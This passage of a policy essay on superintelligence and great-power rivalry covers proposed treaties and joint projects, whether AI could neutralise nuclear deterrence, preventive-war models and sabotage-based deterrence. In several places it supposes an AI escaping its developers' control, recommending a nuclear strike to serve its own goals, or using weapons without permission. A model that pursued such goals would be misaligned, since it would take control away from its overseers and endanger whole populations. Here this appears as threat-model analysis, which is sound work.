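In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the atomic bomb project before anyone had a bomb, in the hope of preventing an arms race. They refused. Bohr's proposal is closer than Baruch's to the bargain that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, although the Americans were already far ahead in 1944. Since nobody tried Bohr's approach, the failure of Baruch's plan in 1946 is only weak evidence against an early agreement.

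### Newer designs

Of these proposals, Carayannis and Draper's universal peace treaty would require the least of governments. States would renounce war with one another before superintelligence arrived, so that neither they nor their machines would treat war as normal. Since the UN Charter already forbids the use of force, another promise would add little unless it changed how governments saw one another. Anyone who agrees with Wendt that anarchy depends on such attitudes will expect more from the treaty than Waltz would have.

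AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario that its writers recommend but do not predict. In this "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, leaving more time for safety research and negotiation. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes it as a treaty on computing power to replace voluntary promises by AI companies. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it permanently. The two governments would still need to agree on who would control it before the delay ended.

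MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, proposes that states agree now on a measurable threshold that would trigger a global convention, and leave the main negotiation until then, when the danger would be harder to deny. The convention would cover AI safety, new resources on Earth and in space, the protection of democracy, people's economic power once machines did most of the work, and possible rights for digital beings. MacAskill and Moorhouse had earlier suggested one possible threshold, the point at which AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' work.

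The threshold is hard to set. If it is too low, governments may not take the convention seriously. If it is too high, one state may already expect to win by the time AI reaches it and, in the square-root example, would offer the others very little. AI companies would also hold most of the data showing whether AI had crossed the threshold.

A joint project would go further than a treaty, because its members would build superintelligence together. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* lists a series of papers on this idea that MacAskill published in January 2026. He and Rose Hadshar have suggested modelling such a project on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Votes depended on investment, and the American share began at about 61 per cent, but a later agreement limited any one member to 40 per cent. The United States therefore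 accepted that its partners could outvote it. But the Soviet Union stayed out for decades and set up a rival network, Intersputnik. The United States also had much less to lose than a state about to build superintelligence would.

These designs would give members very different protection against one another:

| Design | Who holds control | Could other members outvote one? | What leaving would involve |
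|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | An international authority | Yes, with no veto over punishment | Seizing the authority's plants, which would alert everyone |
| Peace treaty | Each state controls its own AI | No | Renouncing the treaty and keeping the AI |
| Plan A | The American and Chinese governments, within agreed limits | No, since the two must agree | Breaking the limits, after which the other would probably do the same |
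| Global convention | Whatever bodies the delegates create | Only if the delegates adopt majority voting | Refusing to sign or carry out the results |
| Joint project | The members' governing board | Yes, if votes follow contributions | Losing access, unless the departing member hosts the computers |

### How a joint project could become the ruler

The main danger of a joint project is that one member or a small group could seize control of it. If its data centres were all in the United States, American soldiers could quickly take them over, and the other members would have helped pay for a system that now ruled them. A few engineers might take control more quietly by training the AI to obey them instead of the board. Bostrom warns that a global authority creates a single point of failure. If a bad ideology or a narrow interest group captured it, there might be no independent state left to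 show a better way.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across several democratic countries. This would make a sudden seizure harder, but one captured site might still be enough to run a stolen copy of the model, because running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it. The member countries could encrypt the model in pieces that worked only when several countries supplied their keys. Each would then have a veto, which would protect it from the others but could also stop the project from acting in an emergency.

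Membership is a problem too. MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies would be safer than any one country building superintelligence alone. That is plausible for people inside the coalition, because their governments could check one another. But to China it would look much like an American bid for dominance with more money and better access to chips, and China might respond with sabotage. Including China would address that fear, but the other members would then have to share their most dangerous knowledge with the rival they trusted least.

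### Where governments stand

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments began to talk regularly about AI, but neither had offered to put its systems under a common authority. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where Beijing writes "AI". The American wording is therefore not evidence that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

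On 10 November, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the purpose was to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but also said that Americans should have no illusions about the countries' differences.

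Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would go beyond the understanding that Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is one side's account, and it mentions no inspections. A government could also comply by having an officer approve whatever the AI recommended.

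The two countries kept competing while they talked. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers could rent in data centres abroad. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. At the wider summit in Shenzhen, Trump told leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

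China has meanwhile founded an organisation of its own. Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, reports that the agreement was signed on 16 July and that the members aim to make AI safe, fair and beneficial. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed it, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The members listed in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any European Union country. The organisation's stated aims do not give it the power to inspect or restrict a member's AI. It may end up organising one side of a rivalry, as Intersputnik did.

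Modest contacts can lead to larger agreements. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere less than two months later, but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. On the same timetable, the United States and China would agree on limits to AI in 2035. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if the two governments do not act.

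## Could superintelligence disarm a nuclear-armed rival?

If states reach no agreement before superintelligence arrives, a leading state that wanted to rule the others would first have to deal with the nuclear weapons they still had. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome those weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is less definite and distinguishes two kinds of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in many ways but would still have to fear their missiles. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear them and could decide its rivals' fate.

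### Why nuclear weapons prevent conquest

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after suffering a nuclear attack. Before 1945, a government usually had to defeat an enemy's armed forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities. In his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon follows the economist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed international politics mainly by removing this requirement. An invader could win every battle and still have its own capital destroyed the same day, and hardly any territory is worth that loss.

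Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States. Without nuclear weapons, it would need a powerful ally to survive a determined American invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but that advantage doesn't make an invasion safe, and it hasn't stopped the Kim family from building bombs.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between two states with second-strike capability is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can beat a stronger one. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a state best when its survival is at stake, and less well against smaller losses. In August 2024, for example, Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, seized part of Russia's Kursk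 region and held most of it for months without provoking a nuclear attack.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI would probably not end this protection, and explained their reasons on the 80,000 Hours podcast. States keep their second strike safe by spreading it out. The United States has missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, while Britain relies entirely on submarines. An attacker would have to deal with all of an enemy's weapons at nearly the same moment, including silo missiles that the enemy might launch on warning, before the attacking warheads landed.

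### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A superintelligence might find submarines by combining many faint clues. Sonar picks up sound, magnetic detectors register steel hulls, and satellite radar can sometimes detect a moving submarine's surface wake. Hendrycks and colleagues call the possible result a "transparent ocean". Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large AI lead could afford enough satellites and underwater drones to create one.

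The main obstacle is the sea. Water blocks radar. Low-frequency sound travels a long way through it but arrives distorted and mixed with the noise of ships. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles and locate every submarine at once, since just one can carry up to 200 warheads. Satellites using lasers might see up to 200 metres down, but only in clear weather. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that drones could follow submarines reliably, because small vehicles have little power and communicate poorly underwater.

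The defender can make its submarines even harder to find by filling the sea with decoys that play recordings of submarines, or by keeping the real ones close to home, where its own navy can remove foreign sensors. Fearon mentions a suggestion that submarines could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. But navies don't always adapt in time. Winter-Levy says the United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, but it could never find them all.

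Mobile launchers look like an easier problem for AI. Satellites and aircraft already collect more images than human analysts can study, and machine learning is good at recognising a particular kind of truck. As early as the 1980s, the Pentagon hoped AI would help it target Soviet mobile launchers, according to a 2018 RAND paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn.

However, an attacker who knows where a launcher is now does not know where it will be when a missile arrives. A truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour for 15 minutes could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it started, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Doubling its speed quadruples the area. To solve this, the attacker would have to watch the truck continuously and correct the weapon's course in flight. Even without equally good AI, the defender can respond with netting over roads, dummy trucks or attacks on the satellites.

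The Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's preferred example, supports the sceptics here. Coalition forces reported destroying about 100 of Iraq's mobile missile launchers, but the US Air Force's postwar survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. This is evidence of how easily an attacker can overestimate its success, but not of what is possible now, because sensors have improved enormously since 1991.

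Secrecy is the attacker's best hope. Winter-Levy points out that if a state learned to extract more from data it already collected, its rivals would see no change, so they would have no reason to buy more decoys or move their submarines. But a new network of sensors across an ocean would give them years of warning.

### Shooting down what survives

An attacker with good missile defences would not have to destroy every weapon on the ground. But a missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and the defences would have to track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. In space, with no air to slow light objects down, a cheap balloon can travel alongside a real warhead as a decoy. AI could help tell them apart, but it would have to learn from tests that the rival could deliberately make misleading. Winter-Levy says the United States has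 discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Pimpale argues that AI could reverse these economics. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defending country will go bankrupt first. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival has no comparable AI, the defender gains the advantage. The rival could still build more missiles, but it might pay more for each one than the defender pays to stop it.

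Pimpale's figures suggest that a tenfold fall in costs would be difficult. At the two American rocket companies he examines, 31 to 51 per cent of spending goes on making and launching the product, and the rest on research and administration. Even if AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall only by half to two-thirds. AI would also have to make production and components much cheaper. Pimpale thinks it could, because many components are expensive for reasons other than their materials. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

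The example also includes only one interceptor for each missile. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any moment most of them are too far from a given launch site to reach a missile. If only one in 100 were within reach, the leader would need 100 interceptors for each extra missile, at a cost of $10 million, and the old ten-to-one disadvantage would return.

A state can also deliver nuclear weapons without ballistic missiles. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, partly in response to American missile defence. Fearon asks why a desperate state would not smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones it had brought deep into Russia on trucks. Even if a superintelligence got very good at searching cargo, it would have to guard every port and road as well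 as the sky, and it would still have to find any bombs already there.

### Silencing the chain of command

A superintelligence might disarm a rival by preventing anyone from ordering a missile launch. The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including warning satellites, radars, bunkers and radio links, and a sufficiently skilled hacker might find a weakness that affects many of them. Winter-Levy considers an attack on command systems the most plausible way for AI to disarm a nuclear power, and the hardest to assess from outside.

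The usual protection is an air gap, meaning that the system has no connection to outside networks. Fearon recommends stricter air gaps and codes printed on paper. But air gaps can fail. Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, reached computers that were not connected to the internet. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people inside the system, although he finds the idea fanciful.

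A successful hack would probably not last long, so the attacker would have to use the time to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Some leaders' bunkers are about 700 metres underground, too deep for even a direct nuclear hit to destroy. Retaliation may be possible even if the leaders are killed. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The letter may contain an order to fire. The Soviet "dead hand" system was also meant to ensure retaliation if the leaders were killed.

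Such precautions strengthen deterrence but can also make accidents more likely. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automated system would have had no officer to make that judgment. Horowitz therefore expects states to take more risks with AI in nuclear systems if they doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

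Automating nuclear threats can also help an aggressor. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, asked British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening nuclear strikes if NATO intervened. Respondents found the threat more believable, and were more willing to back down, when an automated system would carry it out. Survey answers are weak evidence of what a government would do in a real crisis, but these suggest that a state facing a rival that could kill or silence its leaders might make its deterrent more frightening by giving up some control over it.

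### Why nearly succeeding is not enough

Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of a country's 100 warheads. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker would destroy 95 warheads on average but would have only a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of destroying them all.

Whether to take the gamble depends on what victory is worth. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the point at which a first strike becomes worthwhile. If π is the chance of complete success and D is the damage from retaliation, then, ignoring the fixed cost of attacking, victory must be worth at least

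V = (1 − π)D / π

The table sets D at 100:

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives | What victory must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | About 16,800 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 173 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 11 |

Deterrence is therefore very strong against an attacker that can destroy nearly all of a rival's warheads, but it weakens quickly as the attacker gets close to destroying every one. A larger arsenal is harder to destroy completely. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, China has about 600 warheads and is on course for around 1,500 by 2035. If an attacker had a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, independently of the others, its chance of destroying them all would fall from 55 to 22 per cent as the arsenal grew.

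The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that each warhead's survival is independent of the others', since warheads on the same submarine would be lost together. If the 100 warheads were on ten submarines and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of sinking each, its chance of complete success would be 60 per cent rather than 0.6 per cent. A failure of command could matter even more. If the attacker had an even chance of silencing every launcher at once, it would have at least a 50 per cent chance of escaping retaliation, even if it sank no submarines.

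The best mathematical argument for taking disarmament seriously is that several imperfect measures can work well together. If a strike destroyed 95 per cent of a rival's warheads and interceptors stopped 90 per cent of the rest, only one warhead in 200 would get through on average. For an arsenal of 100 warheads, the chance that none reached its target would be about 61 per cent.

Shared causes can also defeat the attacker. A new kind of decoy might fool every sensor, or the whole plan might rest on one mistaken assumption. If there were a 20 per cent chance of such a flaw, and it would let even a few warheads survive, the attacker could be at most 80 per cent confident of success.

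The attacker's leader could not directly check the odds of success. To be 95 per cent sure that a device fails less than once in 1,000 uses, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on a nuclear power even once. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Some parts of the attack are easier to test. A navy could secretly follow a rival's submarines for years and check its predictions when the submarines returned to port, but it could not learn what the rival was holding back for a war.

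Strategists also disagree about how much it would matter if a disarming strike left some weapons intact. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. One, common among academics, holds that an attack that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would still be a disaster for the attacker. The other, which has long influenced American policy, holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that the ability to limit damage makes threats more credible. Pimpale adds that very accurate weapons could use much smaller explosions, so a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That could weaken a leader's moral reluctance to attack, although it would not reduce the threat from surviving warheads.

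The first school has the better argument if a leader wants safety. A leader who expected to lose everything to a rival's AI might accept the loss of two cities.

### Weapons nobody has imagined

These obstacles all concern methods that people can already describe. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of "unknown unknowns", and Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh object that human judgements about the limits of a superintelligence are worthless. Gorillas know a lot about leopards and rival gorillas, but no gorilla could have foreseen the rifle. A strategist who lists the ways to find a submarine may likewise be unable to foresee the method a superintelligence would use.

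Fearon replies that analysts cannot say anything useful about capabilities they cannot conceive of. He compares the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players invent the rules as they go. If superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow, there are infinitely many threats and no defence against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy advanced AI work everywhere. Racing to build superintelligence first would make little sense, because no safeguard could make even one's own government trustworthy with such powers.

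Fearon tries to set some limits on what AI could do. No AI can travel faster than light. If a general chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the choice beforehand. The outcomes of long and complicated events also depend on details that nobody has recorded. These limits are real, but none rules out finding every submarine.

Geist goes further in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that combining the data needed for a disarming strike may be mathematically intractable for any computer. Intractability results often concern exact answers to the hardest cases, however, and an attacker may need only good approximations. Simplified mathematical models of protein folding are intractable in this sense, yet AI now predicts the shapes of most proteins well. But a navy can deliberately create hard cases to mislead an attacker, a problem that does not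 arise in predicting protein shapes. Winter-Levy takes Geist's argument seriously but says he might not go that far.

Fearon's reply is convincing as policy advice, because a government can't buy defences against a weapon nobody has described, but it gives no reason to think such a weapon is unlikely. As Hendrycks and colleagues recall, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. Leo Szilard began working out the idea of a chain reaction the next day, and twelve years later the United States had the bomb. Rutherford misjudged what other people could do in his own field, and judging what a superintelligence could do should be harder.

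A leader considering an attack would be just as ignorant. He would have to risk his own cities on a method he could not understand, with only the AI's assurance that it would work. A misaligned AI might recommend the attack to serve its own goals. These risks should make leaders cautious, but their caution would offer no protection from an AI that already controlled the weapons and did not need anyone's permission to use them.

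### Making the weapons irrelevant

A superintelligence might not need to disarm a rival if it could keep the rival from ever using its weapons. The Soviet Union had roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads when it collapsed in 1991, but they were no help against economic failure, nationalist movements and a loss of belief among its own officials. Ukraine inherited some of the warheads, although Moscow kept the launch codes. By 1996, Ukraine had given up the warheads in return for security assurances and aid.

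AI might bring about something similar deliberately, by influencing a country's politics until people friendly to the leader were in charge. The country would keep its arsenal, but its new government would not want to use it against the leader. Fearon expects AI propaganda to increase distrust and division rather than make a whole population agree. A divided state might well lose influence, but it would not necessarily obey anyone. It could also become more dangerous, particularly if rival factions fought over the weapons.

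Economic dependence is a slower method. If a country's banks, hospitals and power stations all ran on a rival's AI, the rival could demand a series of small concessions by threatening to withdraw the service. A government can't plausibly threaten nuclear war over higher prices for software. By the time a demand was important enough to justify such a threat, the country might be unable to feed itself without the rival's help.

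Past attempts offer little support for this. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they have little power over its most important decisions. He describes the record of sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns against nuclear states as extremely mixed, at best. But North Korea made itself hard to pressure by cutting ties with the world economy. A large trading country that had already adopted its rival's AI would be easier to pressure.

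Dependence is also less secure for the leader than disarmament. A disarmed state cannot quickly recover its weapons, while a dependent state can still threaten to use them if its rulers decide that their survival is at stake. The leader would always have to avoid pushing them that far, without knowing exactly where the limit was.

### What evidence would matter

Much depends on how fast a breakthrough becomes a usable weapon and how fast the threatened state can respond. If a new way to track submarines took three months to put into use and the rival needed two years to adapt, the rival would be exposed for 21 months. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast rise in AI capability could therefore change their conclusion, but they still expect testing, military planning and political caution to slow an attacker down.

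The United States and Britain are building new missile submarines that they intend to use for decades, so their governments evidently expect submarines to remain hard to find at sea. That expectation would look much less safe if a nuclear state began keeping its submarines in port or moved most of its warheads off them. The case for missile defence would be stronger if interceptors repeatedly stopped large salvos with decoys that the interceptors' designers had not seen before, and if the leader's costs fell tenfold while its rivals' costs did not. For command systems, the most worrying evidence would be AI agents that could regularly break into isolated, well-defended networks and stay there unnoticed.

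The best evidence would probably be secret. A government knows where its own submarines are, so it can have its best AI hunt for them and check how many it finds. The US Navy has looked for weaknesses in its missile submarines in a similar way since the Cold War, using the methods available at the time. If the AI began to find them all, the government would have good reason to hide the result from its rivals, who might be running the same test.

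## Would rivals attack before one state gained the advantage?

A state that expects its nuclear weapons to stop protecting it has a reason to act while they still do. It could attack its rival's AI project before the project succeeds. An attack might prevent anyone from dominating the world, or it might start a nuclear war.

### When striking looks better than waiting

Rivals might start a preventive war because nothing would hold the leading state to its promises once it was supreme. This is the most severe form of the commitment problem. Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that great powers tend to start major wars when they are still strong but expect a steep decline. One of his cases is Germany in 1914, whose generals feared that Russia would be too strong for them by about 1917. Historians dispute how much this fear influenced Germany's decision to go to war. A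 rival's superintelligence could cause a steeper decline in less time.

A simple model shows what a threatened government has to weigh. Suppose it values independence at 1 and nuclear war at 0, and values subordination to the winner at s, somewhere in between. If it waits, there is a chance d that it ends up subordinate. If it strikes the rival's project, there is a chance w of nuclear war, and otherwise the strike restores the balance of power. Then:

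- waiting is worth 1 − d(1 − s)
- striking is worth 1 − w

Striking is therefore better when w is below d(1 − s). The table gives that threshold, the highest risk of nuclear war worth accepting:

| Chance that waiting ends in subordination (d) | Subordination is nearly as bad as nuclear war (s = 0.1) | Subordination is half as good as independence (s = 0.5) | Subordination is tolerable (s = 0.8) |
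|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 20% | 18% | 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% | 10% |

With s at 0.1, a government that puts d at 50 per cent should strike even if it sees a 40 per cent risk of nuclear war, but one that puts d at 5 per cent shouldn't accept even a 5 per cent risk. The weapons on both sides could be identical in the two cases, so the decision depends heavily on how likely the government thinks a decisive advantage is.

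The value of s depends on who is deciding and how they expect the winner to behave. A ruling party that expected to lose power, and perhaps its leaders' lives, would put s much lower than many of its citizens would. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney adds that a state able to subdue China might still decide that doing so wasn't worth the lost trade and the resources diverted from its own growth. If Beijing believed that, it would have less reason to attack, but it would be relying on another government's judgment for its survival.

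The model leaves out strikes that fail. Let q be the chance that a strike works, and suppose that after a failure the race simply continues. Writing D for d(1 − s), the threshold becomes

w < qD / (1 − (1 − q)D)

If D is 45 per cent and the strike has an even chance of working, the threshold falls from 45 to 29 per cent. If the strike has a one-in-five chance, the threshold falls to 14 per cent. A failed strike could also make matters worse. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret nuclear weapons programme.

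A government can also wait to learn more. Suppose w is 10 per cent, s is 0.1, and the government thinks d is equally likely to be 5 or 50 per cent. Striking now is worth 0.90, and never striking is worth about 0.75. If spies could first find out which figure was right, the government would strike only if d was 50 per cent, and spying first would be worth about 0.93 on average. Spying first is therefore better unless the risk of losing the chance to strike in the meantime is above about 16 per cent. A fast intelligence explosion could easily raise the risk above that.

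States have attacked nuclear programmes before, but cautiously. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. In 1969, when China had a small arsenal, Soviet officials asked how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but Moscow never ordered one. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash on what makes preventive war more or less likely.

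Rendall and colleagues also give a reason for doubting this. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war when the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even. The missiles would not have brought the United States under foreign rule, so he accepted a much greater danger than he should have according to the model. Leaders who thought they were facing permanent defeat might accept more. They could also be less inhibited if a war had already begun over something else. Delaney points out that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan.

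### Does a race defeat its own purpose?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply a danger of preventive attack. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If so, a Chinese government watching an American project would see a threat to its existence. It might launch a limited attack with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons. Without these assumptions, the United States would not have to race.

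Better security would not solve this problem for the United States, because its rivals would keep up if their spies could steal the project's results and would have more reason to attack if they couldn't. If the AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous, since a system that could defeat every other army could defeat its owner's too.

Katzke and Futerman allow that a state could race without a serious risk of war in any of three situations, but they think none of them helps the case for racing:

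- **The rival is unaware.** It hasn't grasped what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing either, so there is no race that the United States needs to win.
- **The project is secret.** The rival doesn't know how close it is to success. They consider this unlikely, because a project that size would show in its electricity use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers.
- **The race is close.** The rival thinks it may win and so has less reason to attack. But then the leader has no time to spare for making its AI safe, which was supposed to be a benefit of leading.

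The reply about an unaware rival overlooks that a government might want to finish before its rivals noticed, or might want supremacy for its own sake. Secrecy can also be partial. Satellites can find a data centre, but the leader only has to hide the last few months of progress inside it. Of the three cases, the close race is most like the present, with Chinese models a few months behind American ones, and the objection about safety is strong in that case.

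A larger gap in the argument is that a government risks much more by going to war than by racing. A government that put d at 5 per cent might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI as insurance, but it would be foolish to accept a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war for the same reason. Governments that moderately believe in a decisive advantage can therefore race without attacking each other. Racing becomes self-defeating in Katzke and Futerman's sense only if rivals are nearly convinced that AI would give a decisive advantage and think that a strike would work.

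They describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their argument only works with the values given here.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

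That threshold is encouragingly low, but it depends on valuing winning alone at only 2. If a government valued it at 9, it would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would not race. If it valued winning alone above 10, it would race whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of a race keep the value low even for the winner. A government that thought its AI was safe and its rival unlikely to attack would disagree.

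They also show how a government could race despite knowing the danger. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

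### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue more hopefully that if every major power can wreck the others' AI projects, none will dare to try for a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, and think something like it is already taking shape. The possible attacks escalate from hackers quietly spoiling a training run, to open cyberattacks, to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

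Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's AI project before any attack, whereas under nuclear deterrence it retaliates after one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They see MAIM as a way to gain some years in which states could agree on inspections.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project is certain to lose it, so it may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a determined state. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and it might switch to methods its rivals found less alarming. This would slow a bid for dominance rather than deter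 it.

#### Knowing when to act

A rival has to know when a project has become dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than MAIM's supporters admit. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state might hide its data centres or spread the work among many sites. Even if it worked in the open, foreigners could struggle to judge what the resulting system could do. David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, so a foreign intelligence service will find it harder still.

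Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security at most AI companies is lax and that intelligence agencies already spy on rival technology routinely. This is a persuasive argument that rivals could find a project, but a weaker one that they could tell how advanced it is. MAIM's supporters also suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

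Deterrence also usually needs a red line, an act that everyone knows will bring a response. Hendrycks proposes drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs design the next generation without people. Abecassis thinks this is dangerously late, because a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal might follow soon after. States could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Figures from AI companies support him on this. The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge each day rose eightfold without any obvious moment at which a foreign government should have objected.

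Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can also deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find the threshold. They add that small acts of sabotage can show where the line is, and that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years. But the comparison with a cyberattack supports their argument less than they suggest, because an attack that blacks out a country is easy to recognise, while a company that automates a little more of its research each month looks much the same as it did the month before.

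#### Whether sabotage would work

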